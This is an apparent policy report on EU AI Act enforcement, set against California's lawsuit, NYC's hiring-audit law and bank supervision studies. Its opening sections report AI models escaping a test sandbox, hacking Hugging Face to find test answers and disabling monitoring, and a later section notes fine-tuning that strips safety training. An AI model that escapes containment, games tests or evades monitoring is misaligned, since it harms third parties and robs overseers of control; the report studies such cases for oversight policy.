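The incident that did most to prompt the first use of these powers began on 9 July 2026, more than three weeks before those powers took effect. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. The models got out of a supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, the models were looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the models and found that its other customers' models and data were unaffected. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

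Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs, apparently because of OpenAI's announcement, and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. No supervisor is known to have asked for this review. The episode suggests that one company's public admission can lead another to find problems of its own, and that Anthropic's normal checks had missed the break-ins when they happened.

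Both companies told the Commission about these incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in September a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report with the Commission about an incident involving RubyGems, a platform for programmers, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI's models had reportedly used the platform to communicate before the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The Act does not say clearly how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

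Virkkunen admitted in November that officials learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she also said that companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic had had incidents. These companies may not have broken the law, since a developer may be unaware of an incident or think it too minor to report. To learn of incidents, the AI Office relies partly on journalists, victims and companies' willingness to disclose embarrassing information.

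A developer may also believe that the Act doesn't apply. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute its scope. Hardwareluxx explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. In a Commission official's view, the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

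One of OpenAI's two models was unreleased and the other was already available, which makes it easier to argue that the Act applied. A break-in by an unreleased model alone would be a harder case, even though it could be just as dangerous. The Commission could fine a company for not reporting such an incident and wait several years for the court to rule. It would be quicker to publish guidance now saying that an escape from a test environment counts as a serious incident. A company that disagrees could challenge the guidance when the Commission applies it.

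### The first requests for information

Accounts differ on when the AI Office first used its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, gives 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information".

The earlier date is almost certainly right. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Virkkunen on requests sent that week. The same day, Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame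 des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, and that post is probably the source of the later date. The Commission gave reporters details on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Accounts also differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq and Euractiv both say that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, and that a separate group received questions about safety. But TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about 10 companies had received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright ones, so 30 is probably the total. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

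The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also sent guidance on conducting outside evaluations. Developers that have to describe their arrangements when they have an official description of good ones to compare them with have a reason to improve them before answering, but nobody outside the AI Office and the companies can tell whether any did.

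Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. In both cases, companies that had cooperated earlier avoided a formal request, which is a mild version of the reward for openness that Wills recommends.

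The penalty for ignoring a request also seems mild. Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a first request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company if it ignores that too. Article 101 seems to allow a fine for ignoring any request, so the second request may be a matter of policy rather than a legal requirement. The developers did answer the safety questions, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers in November.

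On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

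The Commission's question about changed practices is the closest it has publicly come to asking about lasting change, but a company can answer it by listing new measures. The Commission would learn more by asking again in November 2027 which measures are still in place and how many people work on them.

The pace of enforcement is less encouraging. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, yet four months after the models began their attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still asking how many such incidents there had been. Constantin describes the AI Office's inquiry as an investigation, but in November Virkkunen still said the Commission could open investigations later. By late that month, the Commission had publicly used only the first of its four powers. The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and several researchers and members of the European Parliament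 wrote an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure that it uses the other three. According to Uuk, they also want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties currently depend on the companies' own declarations.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, ten days after the Commission sent its questions, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and sent the company a subpoena in September. Bonta says OpenAI has not answered the state's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

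The state relies on two general laws much older than AI companies. The first, its Unfair Competition Law, bans unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents were escaping. Under the second, public nuisance law, the state claims that OpenAI's practices endanger the community, and it doesn't need to show that anyone was deceived. California's own frontier AI law, SB 53, would have helped less, because a break-in like this one may fall outside its reporting duty.

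Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint describes the attack on Hugging Face as foreseeable, and Bonta called it one of 80 known incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions or goals. It also promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

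The complaint that the state has singled out OpenAI is a weak defence, since similar trouble at Anthropic doesn't make a practice any safer. But it raises a problem for supervision, because some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and research it published a month later showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A rival's lawyers might conclude that their company should publish less. The Commission's assurances about incident reports don't solve this problem, because it cannot promise that an American prosecutor won't use what a company publishes.

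An order to change OpenAI's practices could last longer than most reactions to an incident, because a court can punish a company that stops obeying. Taking away profits would do less to prevent violations, because the company might get to keep them. If a company expects to gain $100 million from cutting corners and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a court will take it away, it still expects to gain $75 million on average. To deter the company, the state would have to take more than the profit or win such cases more often.

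### When a fine deters

The same reasoning applies to supervisors. In the simplest model of deterrence, a company complies if

c ≤ p·F

where c is the cost of complying, p is the probability that officials inspect the company and discover a violation, and F is the fine. Suppose a safeguard costs €100 million a year and a developer without it risks the €600 million maximum fine. The developer will pay for the safeguard only if it thinks the chance of a fine is at least one in six each year. Most fines will be below the maximum, so in practice the chance would have to be higher.

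American factories seemed to follow pollution rules most of the time even when inspections were rare and fines were small, conditions in which, by this rule, companies should often violate. Environmental economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). A regulator can divide companies into two groups and watch one much more closely. A company caught violating moves to the high-scrutiny group and can return only after an inspection finds that it complies. While under high scrutiny, it has two reasons to comply: to avoid the fine and to return to the group that is watched less closely.

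In an invented example, complying costs 10 per period. In the low-scrutiny group, officials inspect 10% of companies each period and move violators to the high-scrutiny group without fining them. In the high-scrutiny group, they inspect 50% and fine violators 16. A company that passes an inspection there has a 50% chance of returning to low scrutiny, so a company that complies has a 25% chance of leaving each period. Companies give each period's costs 0.9 times the weight of the previous period's.

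If the company violates under low scrutiny and complies under high scrutiny, its expected total cost from now on depends on the group it is in. Call this cost V₁ under low scrutiny and V₂ under high scrutiny:

V₁ = 0.9 × (0.1·V₂ + 0.9·V₁)

V₂ = 10 + 0.9 × (0.25·V₁ + 0.75·V₂)

Solving the two equations gives V₁ ≈ 21.7 and V₂ ≈ 45.8, so being in the high-scrutiny group costs the company about 24.1 more. Compliance there pays if

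c ≤ p₂·F + β·p₂·u·(V₂ − V₁)

where p₂ is the inspection rate under high scrutiny, u is the chance of returning after passing an inspection, and β is the 0.9. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 24.1, or about 13.4. Since 10 is less than 13.4, the company complies. The fine alone contributes only 8, which would not have been enough.

Under low scrutiny, the only penalty is a 10% chance of moving to the high-scrutiny group, which amounts to a loss of about 2.2 for the company, so it violates the rules. On average it spends ten periods under low scrutiny before officials catch it, then four under high scrutiny, so it complies in 4 out of 14 periods, or about 29%.

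This is a good result for a regulator with few inspectors. Officials inspect the company in about 21% of all periods. If they inspected at a constant 21% rate and fined every violation they found, the expected fine would be about 3.4 and the company would never comply. But the scheme does not meet the definition of lasting change, because the company complies while officials are watching closely and stops as soon as they relax.

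### Making compliance last

This problem would go away if the regulator also fined violators under low scrutiny and the company made a one-time investment that lowered the running cost of complying. For an AI developer, that investment might mean replacing a team that reviews agents' logs by hand with monitoring built into its software.

Suppose the fine of 16 applies in both groups. A company that always complies has the same costs in each, so V₂ − V₁ is zero and the threat of closer scrutiny has no effect on it. Under low scrutiny, only the expected fine of 10% × 16, or 1.6, then keeps the company in line. It will go on complying if the running cost is below 1.6. Either change alone has no effect on how often the company complies:

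| Running cost | Fine under low scrutiny | Share of periods in which the company complies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 29% |
| 10 | 16 | 29% |
| 1.5 | None | 29% |
| 1.5 | 16 | 100% |

The third row is the least obvious. Even a very cheap safeguard costs something, so if there is no fine under low scrutiny, the company saves money by switching it off.

Close scrutiny also makes investing in permanent safeguards more attractive. When both groups face the fine, a company in the high-scrutiny group would pay up to about 39 to cut its running cost from 10 to 1.5, while one in the low-scrutiny group would pay only about 19. A supervisor who wants a developer to build these safeguards should therefore press for them soon after an incident, while the developer still expects years of close scrutiny.

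The AI Act has no formal groups of this kind, but the AI Office could create something similar by sending some companies more requests and evaluating their models more often. It can already fine any developer, however closely it watches them. If a company facing the €600 million maximum expected a 10% chance of that fine each year, even in quiet times, it would keep any safeguard that cost less than €60 million a year. At a 1% chance, the limit would be €6 million.

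Air pollution enforcement provides evidence that escalation can work on real companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency fines repeat offenders more heavily and can label a plant a "high priority violator". Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, modelled how plants decide when to invest in pollution control, based on how plants and regulators had behaved. They found that fines, investment and the label itself were all costly to most plants. They also estimated that without escalation, and with fines held constant, the damage from pollution would be 164% higher.

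That figure is simulated, because nobody actually abolished escalation, and it depends on the model describing plants' decisions correctly. The finding is still relevant to lasting change because escalation in the model leads plants to invest in pollution equipment, which usually stays in place after the inspector leaves. A developer's safeguards may be easier to remove, since a company can quickly reassign its safety staff and few people outside would notice.

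### How AI differs

Harrington's scheme needs fewer inspectors because it leaves most companies alone most of the time. This suits a regulator overseeing thousands of factories, but only about ten companies received the AI Office's safety questions. In the invented example, inspecting every company in 62.5% of periods would make the expected fine equal to the compliance cost of 10, and every company would comply all the time. With ten companies, that may be feasible. The AI Office's small staff would be a concern if it had to closely supervise hundreds of developers, but it is a poor reason not to closely watch the few that matter most.

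The small number of developers also makes the heaviest penalties harder to use. A regulator can shut down one polluting factory without much effect on the country, but if the Commission withdrew a leading model, it would disrupt the hospitals, software firms and public offices that depend on it, and the developer knows this. Requiring a particular safeguard or restricting a dangerous feature is a more believable threat, so the Commission has another reason to become good at the evaluations that Article 93 requires first.

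The model also assumes that an inspection always reveals whether a company has complied. Inspectors can measure a smokestack's emissions against a limit, but officials may disagree with an AI developer, and with each other, about whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Deterrence weakens both when inspectors miss violations and when they find compliant companies at fault. Suppose each inspection catches 60% of violators but wrongly condemns 20% of compliant companies. Complying then lowers a company's chance of a fine by only 40 percentage points per inspection. With a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 16, the most a company would spend on compliance just to avoid the fine would fall from 8 to 3.2.

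For the worst risks, even perfect inspections might not be enough, because the damage could be far larger than any fine. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs €500 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a €100 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents €1 billion of expected damage a year, so its benefit to society is twice its cost. But a developer facing a maximum fine of €600 million would pay for it only if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was at least 83%. The developer might also lose customers or face lawsuits after a disaster, but it cannot pay out more than it has. Supervisors should therefore not rely on fines for these risks, but use their power to keep a model off the market until the safeguard is in place.

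In Harrington's model, the regulator always carries out its threats, but the Commission has to consider how Washington will react. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. A developer may reasonably wonder whether the Commission would impose a similar fine for a violation of the AI Act.

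Even moderate doubt about whether officials will impose fines could stop a company from complying. In the original example, suppose the company thinks that officials who catch it under high scrutiny will impose the fine only half the time. The expected fine falls from 8 to 4. With the 5.4 that the company gains from the chance of returning to low scrutiny, the benefit of complying is 9.4, which is less than the cost of 10. The company stops complying even under high scrutiny, and its compliance falls from 29% of periods to none.

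The Google case also shows that the Commission is willing to fine an American company despite such pressure. In September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services, according to etailment. But developers will learn more from what the Commission does under the AI Act. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The Commission is unlikely to fine anyone before the six months end in early February 2027, but it could begin evaluating a model from OpenAI or Anthropic by then. An evaluation would probably anger Washington less than a fine, and it would give officials the evidence they need before they can request specific safeguards.

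## How supervision of developers reaches deployers

The AI Office sends questions to the companies that make models but not to a hospital that uses one, so supervision helps the hospital's patients only if it changes the model or what the hospital knows about it. This can happen when the developer passes on technical information, builds in safeguards and sets usage terms, or changes the model because officials order it to. All three routes become less reliable once somebody modifies the model.

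### Information passed down the chain

A developer must tell downstream providers which tasks its model is meant for, which uses it forbids, how to build the model into a product, and where the training and test data came from. According to the European Commission, the developer must provide this information without being asked and keep it up to date throughout the model's life. If the developer doesn't, the downstream provider can complain to the Commission.

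In the hypothetical hospital case from earlier sections, this information goes to the software firm. Suppose it shows that the developer tested the model mostly in English. The firm can then test the model on the hospital's Polish records or choose another one. Even if the firm tells the hospital about the problem, the hospital can only ask for more tests or decide not to buy the tool.

Some firms won't receive even this much. Developers of free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, provided they publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, if a developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, a firm that builds the model into a European product becomes the model's legal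 provider and must answer for it.

Updates are a more common problem. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that a model never counts as new when its own developer trains it further, even after release. The developer has to revise its documentation, but it may keep selling the model under the same name, and the hospital may see no sign of the change.

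### Safeguards and terms of use

A developer's safeguards can protect a hospital that knows nothing about them. If a developer trains its model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, products built on the model will normally refuse too. Developers also set terms of use, which often forbid customers from bypassing safety features, and can cut off customers who break those terms.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) collects evidence that this protection can easily fail. Researchers have cheaply undone models' safety training while keeping most of their abilities. One team covertly fine-tuned (trained further) GPT-4 through OpenAI's own interface until it acted on harmful instructions. Another found that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards.

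Accidental damage to the model's safeguards is the more likely problem for a hospital. The software firm may have weakened them without noticing when it trained the model further on clinical notes. The developer's documentation would still describe the original model, and the hospital would have no reason to doubt it.

A developer can monitor fine-tuning and withdraw access if the model runs on its own computers, but not if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download and alter it. Williams and colleagues point out, however, that a firm with the weights may be better able to find and fix problems than one that can reach the model only through an interface. Open weights therefore leave more of the finding and fixing to the firm, which may not have the staff for it.

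Many companies modify models. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. The experiments show that modification can remove safeguards, but nobody knows how often this has hurt anyone. Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it.

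### Changes ordered at the source

If the Commission made a developer add a safeguard to a model that runs on the developer's computers, every customer could have it the same day. Deployers would not need to do anything, or even know about it. Copies of an open-weight model would stay as they were until whoever runs them installed a new version, and a recall would not delete them.

A deployer that doesn't know about an ordered change may also be unprepared for its side effects. Suppose officials require a developer to block help with chemical weapons, and the developer makes its model refuse to discuss nerve agents. Some farm pesticides are chemically similar to nerve agents, so a doctor treating a poisoned farmer might find that the hospital's tool, which uses the model, no longer summarises the patient's record. The developer should warn its customers before making such a change, and the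 hospital needs a way to work without the tool.

This is all inference so far, because the Commission had not publicly ordered any change to a model by late November 2026. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until someone proves it complies could hurt a business more than a fine.

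### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

A company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only above the one-third computation threshold mentioned earlier. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation went into the original, the European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Even above the threshold, the Commission limits the company's duties to the modification. For example, the company must document what it changed and which new data it used, but not the whole model.

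The threshold spares thousands of small firms a lot of paperwork, but the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the modification makes it. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or teaching it to use a web browser. In that research, most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

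Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a firm fine-tunes it with 1% of that amount. On some tasks, the fine-tuned model might match one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The firm would have to use more than 33 times as many operations for fine-tuning before it acquired any of a developer's duties.

Williams and colleagues consider three ways to deal with such companies. One is for governments to regulate them directly, for instance by making them register, test their versions and report incidents. Officials could then act against a dangerous modification themselves, but they would have to oversee a huge and varied group. Some of these companies also know too little about the underlying model to judge how their changes have affected it.

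Governments could instead make the original developers responsible for modifications to their models. Developers would have to test how modifications could go wrong, vet customers and restrict risky fine-tuning. This would keep the number of supervised companies small. But it would do little about open models, and it may push developers to spy on customers or ban useful changes. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to do training that the parent company is not allowed to do.

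The third option is to add no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance or clearer liability law. Small firms may ignore the guidance, and victims may struggle to prove that a modification caused their injuries.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, and duties on original developers wherever governments regulate them. They recommend direct regulation only if it proves necessary. It would apply only to companies that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have other reasons to think the risk may be unacceptable. Such reasons could include a warning from the developer, a large gain in ability in a dangerous field, or heavy use of computation. These companies would have to register and show that their version is safe enough.

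This is a better test than computation alone because it covers someone who removes safeguards with little computation. But it depends on what the company knows, so it could miss a company that weakened a model's safeguards by accident. Developers could address this for models that run on their own computers by repeating their safety tests on each fine-tuned version and sending the customer the results.

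### What deployers must do themselves

The AI Act also gives deployers their own duties, but only if they use a "high-risk" system. This category, which is separate from systemic risk, covers AI for certain listed purposes, such as hiring and border control, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the national authority. These duties last as long as the deployer uses the system.

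Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the requirement covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain financial systems, such as those that assess people's credit. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, whom the system could harm, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must send the results to the national authority.

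A deployer may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases. Under the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, it must update the assessment if it "considers" that one of the listed elements has changed, so a deployer that does not notice a change has no duty to update.

These duties were due to apply to the listed purposes from 2 August 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products on 2 August 2028, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. For at least 16 months, then, the Commission can fine a model's developer while a hospital using the model has no duties under Articles 26 and 27. Medical-device and data-protection laws still apply.

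In November 2026 the European Commission published a draft form for the Article 27 assessment, which it announced in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Uuk reports that people can comment until 15 January 2027 and that deployers had until 4 December to volunteer to test it. Once the form is final, deployers must use it, and the Commission plans to turn it into an automated online tool. A standard form will make assessments easier to compare, but also easier to complete without much thought.

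Some systems used for a listed purpose are exempt from these duties. According to ITPro, the exemptions cover narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, among others, but never systems that profile individuals. Companies will often decide whether their own systems are exempt, and New York City's experience with hiring software shows how much trouble that can cause.

### Hiring software in New York

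Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers that use certain automated tools to screen job candidates or choose whom to promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex and race every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is their rate divided by the men's, 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, but federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

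In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied the law a few months after it took effect. They chose 391 employers at random from a list of 511, largely companies that had hired Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked what the students found and asked employers to correct any errors.

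| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The numbers don't show that nearly every employer was breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would be covered. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered and doesn't have to explain its decision. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

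An employer that has posted nothing may have no such tool, or may consider its tool outside the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. It may also send its notices by email, which the students could not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell whether the others are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

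Among the 267 employers with New York openings, the rate of compliance with the audit rule could be anywhere from 5%, if the rule covered all of them, to 100%, if it covered only the 14 that had published audits. Public information cannot narrow this range much, so nobody can tell whether compliance is improving.

The published results are hard to interpret for the same reason. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. One company replied that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs in order to comply, which suggests that the law had some effect.

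In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer and had found 116 audits by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some employers or auditors had posted new audits at the old web addresses, which erased the earlier results. Annual audits could show whether a tool's bias is shrinking, but only if past results remain available.

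The city's enforcement did little to fill these gaps. The New York State Comptroller audited the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

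Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that those 32 companies came from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. The review therefore missed employers that had published nothing, which made them safer from this check than employers that had published a flawed audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the law produces hardly any evidence about employers that disclose nothing. The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but it refused to investigate why complaints are so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. It is unclear whether the law allows such a process. Wright and colleagues write that the department has no power to investigate proactively, whereas Timko and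 Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it.

A simple remedy would be to make every large employer file a short statement listing its hiring tools and explaining why it considers any of them outside the law. Officials can check a statement and punish a false one much more easily than they can work out why an employer filed nothing. The EU could ask the same of public bodies. Under Article 27, deployers that consider themselves covered notify the authority, but a hospital that wrongly thinks its system is exempt sends no assessment.

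### A hospital after an update

Suppose that in January 2028 a public hospital starts using the software firm's tool to rank emergency patients by urgency. Article 27 applies because emergency triage is one of the listed purposes. It might not apply if the hospital used the tool only for one-page summaries. The hospital tests the tool on the records of 500 past patients who needed urgent care, and the tool ranks ten of them, or 2%, too low. The doctors accept this error rate because nurses check every ranking. The hospital fills in the form and notifies the authority.

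In April the developer updates the model and sends revised documentation to the firm, which checks that its product still runs and tells nobody. The tool now ranks 4% of urgent patients too low. The hospital sees 600 urgent patients a month, so the number ranked too low rises from about 12 to 24 a month.

If the hospital treats its assessment as a one-off, it will probably miss this. It still uses the tool for the same purpose, with the same patients and nurses, so it has no obvious reason to think the assessment is out of date. The AI Office is unlikely to notice either, because the model reports it receives cover large-scale harm, not triage in one hospital.

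A hospital that manages the risk continuously would have a contract requiring the firm to announce every model change and keep the old version available for a month. After a change, the hospital would rerun its 500 cases on the new version, find about 20 errors instead of ten, and stay on the old version until the firm fixed the problem.

The firm might forget to announce the change, so the nurses would also log every patient the tool ranked too low. If the hospital investigated whenever the nurses logged 20 patients in a month, it would have a false alarm about once every four years and about an 80% chance of catching the April change within the first month. A small hospital with 100 urgent patients a month could not rely on the log. If it investigated at five patients, it would have a false alarm about every 20 months and only a 37% chance of catching the change in the first month. Small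 hospitals therefore depend more on suppliers telling them about updates.

An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would not have changed in April unless somebody had installed the update. The hospital could test the update before installing it, but would have to make sure it didn't miss an important security fix.

All this takes staff time, and somebody in the emergency department needs the authority to switch the tool off. Article 26 gives officials a legal basis for demanding this kind of monitoring. An inspector could check whether a hospital is doing it by asking for the test results from the last model update.

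## What inspections have changed in banking, workplaces and pollution control

Nobody has inspected AI developers, or the hospitals that use their models, for long enough to know what inspections change. Banks, factories and other workplaces have had inspectors for decades, but the effect is hard to measure because officials spend the most time on the firms that worry them. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, found that American banks with poor ratings get two to three times as many hours of supervisors' time as banks with good ones. A simple comparison would therefore suggest that supervision makes banks riskier. Five studies avoid this problem because the amount of scrutiny a firm got depended on something other than its own riskiness, such as an old map or a lottery.

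### The largest banks in each district

The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, through 12 districts whose boundaries have not changed since 1913. In December 2014, the largest company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank can therefore be one of the largest in its own district when it would rank tenth or eleventh in another. Time records for 2006 to 2014 show that supervisors spent more than twice as many hours on roughly the top five banks in each district as those banks' size, complexity and condition would predict.

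Hirtle and colleagues matched each top bank with two similar banks that were not at the top of their own districts, and compared them every quarter from 1991 to 2014. The top banks' profits varied about 40% less than their matches' profits. Their share of bad loans was 25% lower, though this result is less certain and weakened when the researchers accounted for local conditions. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours are associated with 9% to 10% less variation in earnings, which protects a bank about as well as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital. The closely supervised banks were just as profitable as their matches and did not grow significantly more slowly.

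The gap between the two groups was small in ordinary years and widened in the early 1990s, in 2001 and in the financial crisis that began in 2007. Anyone who judged the supervisors by a few calm years would have thought they achieved little.

The closely watched banks were also no more likely to mention a risk committee or a chief risk officer in their filings, and they did not receive more formal demands from supervisors. Any safety gains from supervision therefore came without visible changes to how the banks were organised, which is another reason not to read much into an AI developer's appointment of a head of safety. Formal orders may also work. In a study described on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, banks took less risk after public enforcement actions.

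However, a bank's rank in its district is not random. The biggest bank in a quiet region may have steadier customers, or some other advantage that the matching missed. The comparison also excluded the largest American banks, which most resemble the leading AI developers, because they had no match. Hirtle and colleagues could not test what happens when a bank loses its extra attention, because 96% of top banks stayed at the top from one quarter to the next, and those that fell out had often been growing more slowly than other banks in their district, which could itself affect their risk.

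### Two supervisors for nearly 500 lenders

A badly planned office move in 1983 showed what happens when supervision drops sharply. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studied savings and loan associations, which mostly made home mortgages. A regional office in Little Rock supervised those in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. That September the office moved to Dallas, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned rather than go. Only two of the 11 who stayed worked in the field, and they divided nearly 500 lenders between them. In later years, a supervisor normally had three.

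The rules did not change, and they were the same for federally chartered lenders across the country. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared the district's 170 or so federally chartered lenders with those elsewhere, from the end of 1981 to the middle of 1985. Risky property investments, such as loans for land development and commercial buildings, began at about 7.5% of assets in the district, according to their 2017 draft. After the move, these investments rose on average by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than in other districts, and by the end of 1985 the gap was more than 7 points. The district's lenders also grew 15% to 21% faster than those elsewhere.

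An official who read only the lenders' reports would have thought they were becoming safer. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, rose slightly compared with other districts. But the lenders were making more use of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without these, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to lenders elsewhere.

In early 1986, 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts arrived for six weeks of examinations. For many lenders it was the first full examination in two or three years. The extra risk stopped growing when the examiners arrived and shrank in later years, but the lenders had already made the loans. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the government's insurance fund. They based this rough estimate on how often lenders with similar investments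 failed in the rest of the country.

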